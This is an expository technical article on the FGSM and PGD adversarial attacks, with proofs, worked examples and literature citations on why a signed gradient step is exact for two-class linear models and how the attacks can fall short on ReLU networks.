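# FGSM and PGD attacks on linear models and on deep networks

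## The two attacks, and what "weaker" can mean

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) slightly change an input that a trained machine-learning model classifies correctly, such as a photograph, so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how fragile classifiers are. One claim is that both attacks do the most damage to linear models, the simplest kind of classifier, and less to deep neural networks. Whether this is true depends partly on what "less damage" means.

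### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM with an attack on GoogLeNet, a deep network that sorts photographs into classes. The attack moved the values in a picture of a panda up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon, although a person would still see a panda.

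According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to generate them with gradients. One group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, work from 2013), applied a single method to linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks.

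FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which means the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights. This assumption lets researchers test a model against the worst adversary it could face. Few real attackers know that much or work that way. In one case described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Both FGSM and PGD are untargeted in the form described below, so any wrong class counts as a success.

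### The budget, the loss and the input gradient

An attacker with unlimited freedom could simply replace the panda with a gibbon, so the attack needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm is the rule for measuring that change. Write δ for the list of changes to the individual features (for an image, the pixel values). Two norms matter most:

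- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ budget lets every feature move by up to ε, all at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … ). Under an ℓ2 budget, a large change to one pixel uses up what the others could have had.

In a 28 × 28 image, which has 784 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.28. Changing only one pixel, by 0.28, gives the same ℓ2 norm but an ℓ∞ norm 28 times as large. A statement that a model is robust "at ε = 0.1" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the norm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits on the norm match real threats poorly, but defend them because a precise limit makes robustness computable in principle.

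The attacker also needs to know which changes to the input make the model perform worse. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on input x when the true class is y. For most classifiers it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30.

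The input gradient, ∇ₓL, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input features, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per feature. A positive entry means that slightly increasing that feature raises the loss, and a negative entry means that slightly decreasing it does. An attacker uses this gradient to change the input so that the loss rises, while training uses the derivative with respect to the weights to lower the loss. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, because the true class may still have the highest score.

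### FGSM and PGD

FGSM takes one step of size ε along the sign of the input gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Suppose an input has three features, the loss gradient at that input is (0.3, −0.02, 1.5), and ε is 0.1. FGSM adds 0.1 to the first feature, subtracts 0.1 from the second and adds 0.1 to the third. It ignores the sizes of the gradient entries because the ℓ∞ constraint limits each feature separately, so changing one feature less doesn't allow a larger change to another. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by replacing the loss around x with a linear approximation. For a two-class linear model, the resulting step increases the loss as much as the constraint allows. For other models, its quality depends on how well the approximation holds out to a distance of ε.

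PGD does not trust one gradient that far. It takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form now in general use. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting point x₀. This is either the original input x or a random point within the budget around it.
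2. Compute the input gradient at the current point xₜ and move every feature by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget. If a feature now lies more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. If computing time allows, restart from new random points and keep the most damaging result.

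In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

PGD is the same as FGSM when it takes a single step of size α = ε with no random start. Some papers call the many-step version without a random start the Basic Iterative Method, or iterative FGSM. For an ℓ2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change δ to length ε if it is longer than ε.

"PGD" identifies a specific attack only when its settings are given. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Their most computationally intensive version took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, for a total of 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

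### Linear models and deep networks

A linear model computes a weighted sum of the input features, s(x) = w·x + b, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the result. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both have this form but minimise different losses in training. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w everywhere, so moving the input never changes the direction in which the attacker should push a feature.

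A deep network passes the input through several layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), its output is 1, and raising x₁ raises the output. At (0.4, 1), the weighted sum is −0.2, so the output is 0 and stays there under small changes to either feature.

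A network of ReLU units behaves like a linear model as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the gradient can change, and directions that looked harmless at the original input may become damaging. This is why we expect PGD to do better than FGSM on networks. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) describes single-step methods as assuming linearity, whereas PGD explores more of the non-linear landscape. PGD can still get stuck, because the loss of a deep network may have many local maxima, points where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher value exists elsewhere in the budget. Random restarts are the standard remedy, as *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explain.

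### Three meanings of "weaker"

People who call an attack weaker on deep networks usually mean that it removes less accuracy at a given ε. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker changes each of them within the budget. Any particular attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An image on which PGD succeeds is certainly not robust, but a better attack might also succeed on some of the remaining images. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) therefore labels its figures as upper bounds. Evaluators can tighten the bound by running several different attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives them all. AutoAttack, the set of attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020),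 is based on this idea.

Starting accuracy and the choice of ε can both distort a comparison of this kind. A model that was 99% accurate before the attack can lose more accuracy than one that was 80% accurate, so the drop and the final accuracy can rank two models differently. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can withstand an attack with that budget. At a very small ε, most models look robust, so differences between models show up at values between these extremes.

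A separate matter is how close the attack comes to the worst-case perturbation, the change within the budget that raises the loss most:

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

FGSM and PGD are both approximate methods for solving this problem. The gap between the loss they reach and the true maximum measures how far the attack falls short. Accuracy may not reveal this gap, because an attack can miss the maximum and still push the input into a wrong class. Carlini and colleagues say the maximum is usually intractable to compute exactly. Exact solvers, which find the true worst case or prove that no perturbation succeeds, exist for some networks but need a lot of computation. Where they are impractical, the best result from many attacks can stand in for the true optimum. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, defines an optimality score for this purpose.

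The remaining quantity is the minimum adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify a given input. It depends only on the model and the input, not on the attack used. An attacker who wants the smallest change stops as soon as the input crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. Biggio and colleagues thought this was a poor strategy in practice because a defender could undo it by slightly adjusting the decision threshold, so they had their attacker go as far past the boundary as the budget allowed. The minimum distance is still a useful measure of robustness because it does not depend on a choice of ε.

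These quantities fit together in a simple way. A correctly classified input is robust at ε if its minimum adversarial distance is larger than ε. It follows that

accuracy under attack = true robust accuracy + share of inputs on which the attack failed although a damaging change within the budget exists

A high figure on the left can come from either term on the right.

### A worked example with two models

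The smallest possible case has one input feature. A positive score means the model predicts the correct class. The input is x = 0.1 and ε is 1, so the attacker can move x anywhere between −0.9 and 1.1. Model A is linear, with score 1 − x. Model B is a network with two ReLU units and score 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(−x − 0.5).

At x = 0.1 both scores fall as x rises, so FGSM moves x to 1.1 in both cases. Model A's score drops from 0.9 to −0.1, and the attack succeeds. Model B's score drops from 0.95 to 0.45, so its answer is still correct. Moving x the other way, to −0.9, would have lowered Model B's score to −0.6. The gradient at 0.1 does not reflect this drop because the unit that causes it is inactive there. Model B's boundary is closer to x = 0.1 than Model A's, at a distance of 0.85 compared with 0.9.

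PGD from the original input does no better on Model B, since it moves to 1.1 and stays there. A random start helps only if it lands below −0.5, where the second unit is active. The chance of that is one in five, so ten random starts would all miss about one time in nine.

The same thing can happen across a whole test set. The figures in this table are invented, for 100 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1:

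| | Model A (linear) | Model B (network) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90 | 90 |
| Correct after FGSM | 20 | 50 |
| Correct after an exact solver's attack | 20 | 10 |
| Images on which FGSM missed a damaging change | 0 | 40 |
| Median minimum adversarial distance | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The solver shows that the network, Model B, is the less robust model, even though it classifies 30 more images correctly under FGSM. It keeps more accuracy only because FGSM failed on 40 images that a better attack would have made it misclassify. If 50 images had also remained correctly classified under the solver, the same FGSM result would have reflected real robustness.

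### The claim and the evidence that bears on it

The claim under test is that FGSM and PGD do most damage to linear models and less to deep networks. The argument for it is that both attacks follow the gradient, which fully describes how a linear model's output responds to its input but describes a deep network's response only near a given input. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced FGSM, argued nearly the opposite. They proposed that common networks are too linear to resist a linear attack, because their designers choose nearly linear units, such as the ReLU, to make training easier. On that view, an attack that suits linear models should also work well on networks.

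Robustness to each attack also needs to be judged separately, because a network that resists FGSM's single step may still be fooled by PGD. Carlini and colleagues write that FGSM "was never intended to be a strong attack" for evaluating a network's robustness.

Proofs can establish what a gradient step achieves on a linear model and how far the guarantee extends to networks with hidden layers. The most direct evidence of how much accuracy the attacks remove comes from experiments that train both kinds of model on the same data and attack them with the same perturbation budget. Only exact solvers, or much stronger attacks where exact solvers are unavailable, can show whether FGSM and PGD missed a damaging perturbation. Measuring how much a trained network's input gradient changes within the budget can help explain why an attack does or does not miss. These measurements also help expose gradient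 masking, in which damaging perturbations exist but the gradient does not lead attacks to them.

Experiments differ in how much computation they allow the attacker, and this alone can make one model look weaker than another. *AttackBench* criticises comparisons in which each attack has its own settings and its own number of calls to the model, so it caps the number of calls. Comparisons between models need the same caution, because twenty steps of PGD may be far more than a linear model needs and too few for a deep network.

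## Why one signed gradient step is the worst case for a linear model

For a linear model with two classes, a simple formula gives the worst-case perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget, and FGSM computes exactly that perturbation.

### The proof for two classes

The true class is y = +1 or y = −1. The model is right when its score s(x) = w·x + b has the same sign as y, which means the margin, y(w·x + b), is positive. The usual training losses depend only on the margin and never rise as it grows. Logistic regression uses log(1 + e^(−margin)), and the linear support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). An attacker can therefore raise the loss only by lowering the margin.

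1. Changing x to x + δ changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ, whatever x was. The margin changes by y times this sum.
2. No feature may move by more than ε, so feature i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|.
3. All the features together can therefore lower the margin by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁, so the limit is ε‖w‖₁.
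4. The attacker reaches this limit with δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which moves every feature by the full ε in its harmful direction. An ℓ∞ budget allows all these moves at once.
5. FGSM makes the same choice. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is the slope of the loss (with respect to the margin) times y·w. The slope is negative, so the sign of the gradient is −y·sign(w).

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, treat this as a classic result and derive the limit in step 3 from Hölder's inequality. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, prove that FGSM is optimal for any convex loss that never increases as the margin grows. Only the sign of the loss's slope matters, so the same perturbation is the worst case for logistic regression and for a support vector machine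 with the same weights. The one practical exception is a slope of exactly zero, as with the hinge loss at margins above 1. The gradient then gives FGSM no direction, so the attacker must take the direction from w.

It follows that an attacker can make the model misclassify an input exactly when

y(w·x + b) < ε‖w‖₁

When ε‖w‖₁ equals the margin, the attacker can only bring the score to zero, a tie. The minimum adversarial distance in the ℓ∞ norm is therefore the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. A linear model's true robust accuracy at any ε is the fraction of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a minimum distance above ε, so an evaluator can compute it without running an attack. Accuracy under FGSM equals this figure because, on a linear model, FGSM finds a change that causes misclassification whenever one exists within ε.

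### Other norms

The same argument works for any norm if we replace ‖w‖₁ with the dual norm. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value of w·d over all changes d of size at most 1. Ribeiro and colleagues state the general theorem that an attacker who can make a change of size at most ε can shift a linear model's score by up to ε‖w‖\* in either direction. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) derives the attacker's best change for the three common norms from a single formula.

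| Budget | Best use of the budget | Largest drop in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: no feature changes by more than ε | Change every feature by ε | ε‖w‖₁, from the sum of the weights' sizes |
| ℓ2: the change has length at most ε | Change each feature in proportion to its weight | ε‖w‖₂, from the length of the weight vector |
| ℓ1: the sizes of all changes add up to at most ε | Spend everything on the feature with the largest weight | ε‖w‖∞, from the largest weight |

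Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack is a step along the gradient, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. A sign step of the same length changes each of the n features by ε/√n and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁/√n, which is smaller unless all the weights have the same size. Suppose that 84 of 784 features have weights of size 0.1 and the other 700 have weights of size 0.001. The gradient step lowers the margin by 0.92ε, but the sign step lowers it by only 0.33ε, because most of the features it changes barely affect the score.

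*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) reports this waste in a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The weights are close to zero in a border a few pixels wide, yet FGSM changes those pixels as much as any others. The paper also tests an attack that scales up the actual gradient and then clips each pixel's change to ε = 0.25. FGSM was slightly stronger under this ℓ∞ budget, with an error rate at most 0.2 percentage points higher, but it caused more distortion in the ℓ2 norm (4.57% compared with 4.00%).

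### Why PGD gains nothing

Recomputing the gradient after every step, as PGD does, makes no difference on a two-class linear model. The slope of the loss varies in size from point to point but not in sign, so each component of the gradient keeps its sign. Each feature therefore moves by α in the same direction at every step until it reaches its limit of ε, where the projection holds it. Starting from the original input, PGD takes ε/α steps, rounded up, to reach the same corner of the budget that FGSM reaches in one. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat PGD and FGSM as the same method on linear models.

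With Mądry and colleagues' MNIST settings (40 steps of 0.01, ε = 0.3), PGD started at the original input reaches the corner of the ε-ball after 30 steps, and the last ten steps have no effect.

A random start can make PGD weaker than FGSM. A feature that starts at the opposite end of its range from its target is 0.6 away, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4. If the starting values are uniform over the budget, a third of the features stop short, and the margin falls by about 89% of the possible amount on average. Sixty steps would guarantee the full drop. Running too few steps from a random start will make a linear model look more robust than it is. Restarts have no other value here, since there are no suboptimal local maxima for PGD to escape.

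### The attack compared with random noise

Suppose a linear model of 28 × 28 images has 784 weights, each either +0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 0.25. Changing one pixel by ε moves the score by 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. FGSM chooses the sign of each change so that all 784 move the score in the same direction, for a total of 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. In logistic regression, that is enough to lower the probability of the correct class from 98% to 50%.

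If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, most of the contributions to the score cancel out. The score shifts by zero on average, with a standard deviation of √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. An input with a 98% probability of the correct class would typically stay between 97.8% and 98.3%. The attack changes every pixel by the same amount as this noise but moves the score 28 times as far as one standard deviation of the noise.

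The ratio is √784 = 28 only when all the weights have the same magnitude. In general it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which lies between 1 and √n. For the model with 84 large weights and 700 small ones, it is about 10.

For the same reason, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with a mean of zero often has almost no effect on the score and in many cases lowers the loss. In their experiment with a neural network for handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM was 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

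### What happens as the number of features grows

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the input has n features and the average size of a weight is m, the attacker can change the score by up to εmn, which is the limit from the proof because mn equals ‖w‖₁. Each feature changes by only ε regardless of n, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. With enough features, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

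This argument assumes that the average weight doesn't shrink as n rises and that the margins don't grow equally fast. MIT's *lecture 11*, a set of course notes on adversarial examples, allows for exceptions to the assumption about weights by saying that a weight vector with many dimensions "usually" has a large ℓ1 norm.

Neither assumption always holds, so extra features do not by themselves make a linear model more fragile. Suppose we enlarge every 28 × 28 image to 56 × 56 by replacing each pixel with four copies. If we divide each weight by four and give the result to all four copies, the model produces the same score on every image. The number of features has quadrupled, but ‖w‖₁ and every minimum adversarial distance are unchanged. If we instead keep the weights at their old size and multiply b by four, the margins quadruple along with ‖w‖₁, so the distances are still the same.

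They can do so when a model builds its accuracy out of many weak features. Imagine that every feature averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent, normally distributed variation around the average and a standard deviation of 1. A model with equal weights and b = 0 then has the following accuracy:

| | 49 features | 784 features |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76% | 99.7% |
| Worst case at ε = 0.05 | 64% | 92% |
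| Worst case at ε = 0.2 | 24% | 0.3% |

The effect of adding features changes at ε = 0.1, the distance from each class average to the midpoint between them. With a smaller budget, the attacker cannot cancel the average signal in a feature, so adding features makes the model more robust. With a larger budget, the attacker can reverse the average signal in every feature, so adding features makes the model give the wrong answer more reliably. This is because the average margin and the attacker's effect both grow in proportion to n, while the natural variation of the score grows only with √n. High dimension is dangerous in this example because it allows near-perfect accuracy from signals that are each smaller than the budget.

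### Where the guarantee ends

The proof requires two classes and features that can each change freely by up to ε. Real data often do not meet one of these conditions.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker cannot darken a pixel that is already black. FGSM remains exact if the attacker clips the result to this range, because each feature still has its own interval of permitted values and the best attack still moves it to the harmful end. However, the margin may drop by less than ε‖w‖₁. If every pixel is 0 or 1 and half of the harmful moves would leave the range, the drop of 3.92 in the example above shrinks to 1.96. Under an ℓ2 budget, clipping after a gradient step is not exact, because the attacker could have used the clipped part of the budget on other pixels.

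A linear model with more than two classes has a weight vector wₖ for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. To make rival class k overtake the true class y, the attacker has to close the gap between their scores, which it can narrow by at most ε‖wₖ − wᵧ‖₁. This is the two-class problem with wₖ − wᵧ in place of w. An exact attack solves this short problem once for each rival and keeps the most successful result. Raghunathan and colleagues define the optimal attack through these score gaps. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) describes the ℓ2 version for linear support vector machines, which computes the distance to each rival and chooses the nearest.

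The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum of the directions wₖ − wᵧ, each weighted by the probability that the model gives to rival class k. FGSM on this loss steps along the sign of that sum, so it can miss the best attack toward any one rival.

With three classes, a gradient attack on a linear model can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, which cannot happen with two classes. Suppose the input is (0, 0) and ε is 0.5. The true class has a constant score of 2, rival A scores 3x₁ − 2x₂, and rival B scores −2x₁ + 3x₂. Moving to (0.5, −0.5) raises A's score to 2.5, so the model gives the wrong answer. But at (0, 0) the two rivals are equally probable, so the gradient weights them equally and points toward increasing both features. FGSM therefore moves to (0.5, 0.5), where A and B each score only 0.5 and the answer stays correct. PGD from the original input ends at the same point.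 With a random start and small steps, PGD finds a successful attack about 84% of the time.

Repeating the calculation for each rival class determines whether any perturbation within the budget can cause an error. It may not give the highest possible cross-entropy, because that loss depends on all the rivals at once.

Many inputs outside image classification consist of yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word. Changing such a feature by 0.25 is meaningless, so a more natural budget limits how many features the attacker may flip. The best attack on a two-class linear model is then to rank the possible flips by how much each lowers the margin and make the top ones. This attack differs from FGSM but is just as easy.

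A signed step may not be the worst case when features are linked. Suppose two features are shares of a total, so one must fall by as much as the other rises, and the attacker wants to raise the score 3x₁ + 2x₂. The sign step raises both features equally. Projecting it back onto the permitted changes cancels it, so repeating it in PGD achieves nothing. Raising x₁ by ε and lowering x₂ by ε would have increased the score by ε. The attacker can still find the best change exactly with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under such constraints, but can no longer read it off the signs of the weights.

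### Adversarial training in closed form

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low when every training input is under attack. This requires solving a maximisation inside a minimisation: for each candidate set of weights, the attacker finds the worst change to each input. For a two-class linear model, the formula for the worst case removes the inner problem. With h for the loss as a function of the margin, training means choosing w and b to minimise the average of

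h( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ )

over the training inputs. The attacker no longer appears, and the formula simply subtracts the worst-case drop from every margin.

Minimizing the worst-case loss over the weights is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The margin is linear in the weights, so subtracting the convex term ε‖w‖₁ leaves a concave function. Applying a convex, non-increasing loss to a concave function gives a convex one. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proves the corresponding result for regression with squared-error loss.

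Ribeiro and colleagues use this structure to build faster solvers. Training on FGSM examples minimises the same function, but the term ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero, which slows gradient descent. They add a variable for the size of the worst-case drop, which makes the function smooth. The guaranteed error after k steps then shrinks in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with acceleration, instead of 1/√k. Their regression solver, which uses a different reformulation, took under five minutes on genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

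The subtracted term resembles the penalty on the size of a model's weights that is often added to the training loss. Ribeiro and Bach (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that adversarial training of linear regression can be equivalent to two standard methods that use such a penalty, ridge regression and the Lasso. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that in classification, the subtracted term's effect can fade once the model classifies the training inputs with large margins, because the term sits inside the loss function, whereas a penalty added outside it never fades.

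Galloway and colleagues dispute how often this happens. In their experiments on 3s and 7s, the effect did not fade by itself with ε = 0.25, and training failed altogether with ε = 0.5. They also found that the original formula for logistic regression, corrected above, misplaced the label y, so the attack hurt one class and helped the other.

The convex problem still has a well-defined solution at ε = 0.5, but it is a model that ignores its input, which explains the failure. When the two classes are equally common, setting every weight to zero is an optimal solution once ε reaches half the largest difference between the class averages in any single feature. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so those averages differ by at most 1, and ε = 0.5 is always enough.

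### Exact attacks and robust linear models

How much accuracy FGSM removes from a linear model depends on how large the margins are relative to ‖w‖₁, so the attack's exactness does not imply that linear models are fragile. In the example with 784 weights of size 0.02, ‖w‖₁ is 15.68. An input with a margin of 8 has a minimum adversarial distance of 8/15.68 = 0.51, so no perturbation with ε = 0.25 can make the model misclassify it. Small weights alone do not indicate robustness, because halving w and b halves both the margins and ‖w‖₁ and leaves every distance unchanged.

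Galloway and colleagues showed how much this ratio can vary between models of the same type. They trained a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights, from a starting point based on the average 3 and the average 7. Its error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 59%, compared with the 99% that Goodfellow and colleagues reported for the same task, although FGSM gives the exact worst case for both models. In exchange, its error rate on unaltered images was higher, at about 4% instead of 1.6%.

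Making a model more resistant to attacks in one norm may also make it less resistant to attacks in another. Galloway and colleagues found that a linear model trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM well but dropped to chance accuracy when an attacker set a small number of well-chosen pixels to 1. The ordinary model withstood that attack better but FGSM much worse. The dual norms may explain this difference, because training against an ℓ∞ attack keeps the sum of the weights' absolute values small but tolerates a few large weights, which an attacker limited to a few pixels can exploit.

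## What theory says about networks with hidden layers

FGSM is exact on a two-class linear model because each entry of the input gradient keeps the same sign everywhere within the budget. Hidden layers remove that guarantee, and how far FGSM can fall short of the best attack depends on how much the gradient changes within the budget.

### How far FGSM can fall short

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. Suppose that at every other point within the ℓ∞ budget, the gradient differs from g by at most γ in the ℓ1 norm, so the absolute differences add up to at most γ over all features. This limits FGSM's shortfall:

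1. Move in a straight line from x to x + δ. To get the change in the loss, multiply the average gradient along the line by δ, feature by feature, and add up the results.
2. Use g in place of the average gradient. Since no feature moves by more than ε, this alters the result by at most γε. The new loss is therefore within γε of L(x) + g·δ.
3. The sum g·δ is never larger than ε‖g‖₁, so no perturbation can raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γε.
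4. FGSM makes g·δ equal to ε‖g‖₁, so it raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γε.

FGSM's loss is therefore within 2γε of the maximum. If γ is a tenth of ‖g‖₁, FGSM achieves at least 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of the largest possible increase. Once γ reaches ‖g‖₁, the formula no longer guarantees that FGSM raises the loss.

A large γ does not prove that FGSM fails, because sign changes in the gradient are what weaken FGSM, and γ can be large without them. For example, if every entry of the gradient doubled but kept its sign, γ would equal ‖g‖₁ and FGSM would still find the exact worst case.

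The same argument works for the margin of a two-class network, with g and γ now describing the margin's gradient. FGSM always succeeds when the margin is below ε(‖g‖₁ − γ), and no attack can succeed when it is above ε(‖g‖₁ + γ). FGSM can miss a damaging perturbation only when the margin is between these two values.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, we can compute an upper bound on γ from the weights. A unit with input weights wⱼ and output weight vⱼ adds vⱼwⱼ to the gradient of the score only while it is active. An attacker can change the unit's weighted sum by at most ε‖wⱼ‖₁, so the unit can switch between active and inactive only if the sum starts within that distance of zero. Adding up |vⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖₁ over the units that can switch gives the bound. It is often far too high, because some of those units cannot switch at the same time and their effects on the gradient partly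 cancel.

### Overshooting and moving the wrong way

In a network with a single input feature, FGSM can step past the inputs that the network misclassifies. In this example, the attack starts at x = 0 with ε = 1, and the network misclassifies an input when the score it outputs is below 0.

The network has the score 1 − 3x + 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). At x = 0 the score is 1 and falls as x rises, so FGSM moves to x = 1. But the ReLU unit switches on at x = 0.5, and from there the score rises, returning to 1 at x = 1. FGSM therefore leaves the score unchanged. The lowest score is −0.5, at x = 0.5.

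PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches 0.5 and then alternates between 0.5, where the score is −0.5, and 0.6, where it is −0.2. Both points are successful attacks. With steps of 0.4, PGD alternates between 0.4, where the score is −0.2, and 0.8, where it is 0.4, so an attacker who keeps only the last point succeeds or fails depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

FGSM would have succeeded on this network with a smaller budget, since a step of ε = 0.5 reaches the lowest point. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore rise as ε grows, although true robust accuracy cannot. On a two-class linear model, accuracy under FGSM cannot rise either.

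Smaller steps don't help PGD when the gradient points away from the damaging region, as it did for Model B in the earlier worked example. There, PGD could succeed only with a random start on the right side of the input.

Random restarts can be much less effective when there are many features. For example, if PGD reaches the damaging region only when each of ten features starts in a particular quarter of its range, about one start in a million will work.

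### What a network can represent

Hidden layers make the attacker's search harder, but they can also make a model more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that criticising deep networks for their vulnerability is partly misguided, because a network can at least represent a function that resists attack. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. It can therefore be nearly constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points. A linear model cannot do this, because its score has the same slope everywhere.

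A network's score can be flat around an input without the network being robust there. Consider a network with one feature and the score ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. The score is −1 for every x below −1, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. Its decision boundary is at x = 0, the same as that of a linear model with score x. An input at x = 2 is therefore 2 away from the boundary in both models, and a budget of 2.5 is enough to fool either.

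FGSM succeeds on the linear model by moving the input to −0.5. On the network, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so FGSM and PGD started from the original input do not move it. PGD with a uniform random start succeeds 30% of the time, when the start lands on the slope. The two models make the same decision on every input, but the attack results alone would suggest that the network is more robust, which is a small example of gradient masking.

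### How flexibility limits robustness

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) studied how robust the classifiers in a family can be, regardless of how they are trained. They measured robustness by ρ, the average minimum adversarial distance in the ℓ2 norm.

For linear models the argument is short. Take two equally common classes and a linear model with b = 0 that makes no errors. The distance from x to the boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖₂. Averaged over all inputs, this is half of w·(m₊ − m₋)/‖w‖₂, where m₊ and m₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. That quantity is largest when w points along m₊ − m₋, so ρ cannot exceed half the distance between the class averages. If the model has an error rate R and no input is longer than M, the limit becomes

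ρ ≤ ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ + 2MR

An accurate linear model must therefore be fragile whenever the class averages are close together. By the same reasoning in the ℓ∞ norm, the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary of an error-free model is at most half the largest difference between the class averages in any single feature. At a perturbation budget equal to this limit, adversarial training can produce a linear model that ignores its input.

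Fawzi and colleagues derive the limit from a more general result. Suppose that an input with score f(x) is never further from the boundary than τ|f(x)|^q, for some constants τ and q with q no larger than 1. Then

ρ ≤ 4^(1−q) · τ · (p₊E₊ − p₋E₋ + 2FR)^q

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of the two classes, E₊ and E₋ are the average scores in each class, and F is the largest absolute score. Linear models satisfy the condition with q = 1 and τ = 1/‖w‖₂.

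Quadratic classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of products of pairs of features, satisfy the condition with q = ½. Their limit depends on how much the average products of feature pairs differ between the classes, so the limit can be large even when the class averages are identical. Networks of ReLU units compute piecewise linear functions and also satisfy the condition, but Fawzi and colleagues did not work out τ for them and so give no numerical limit.

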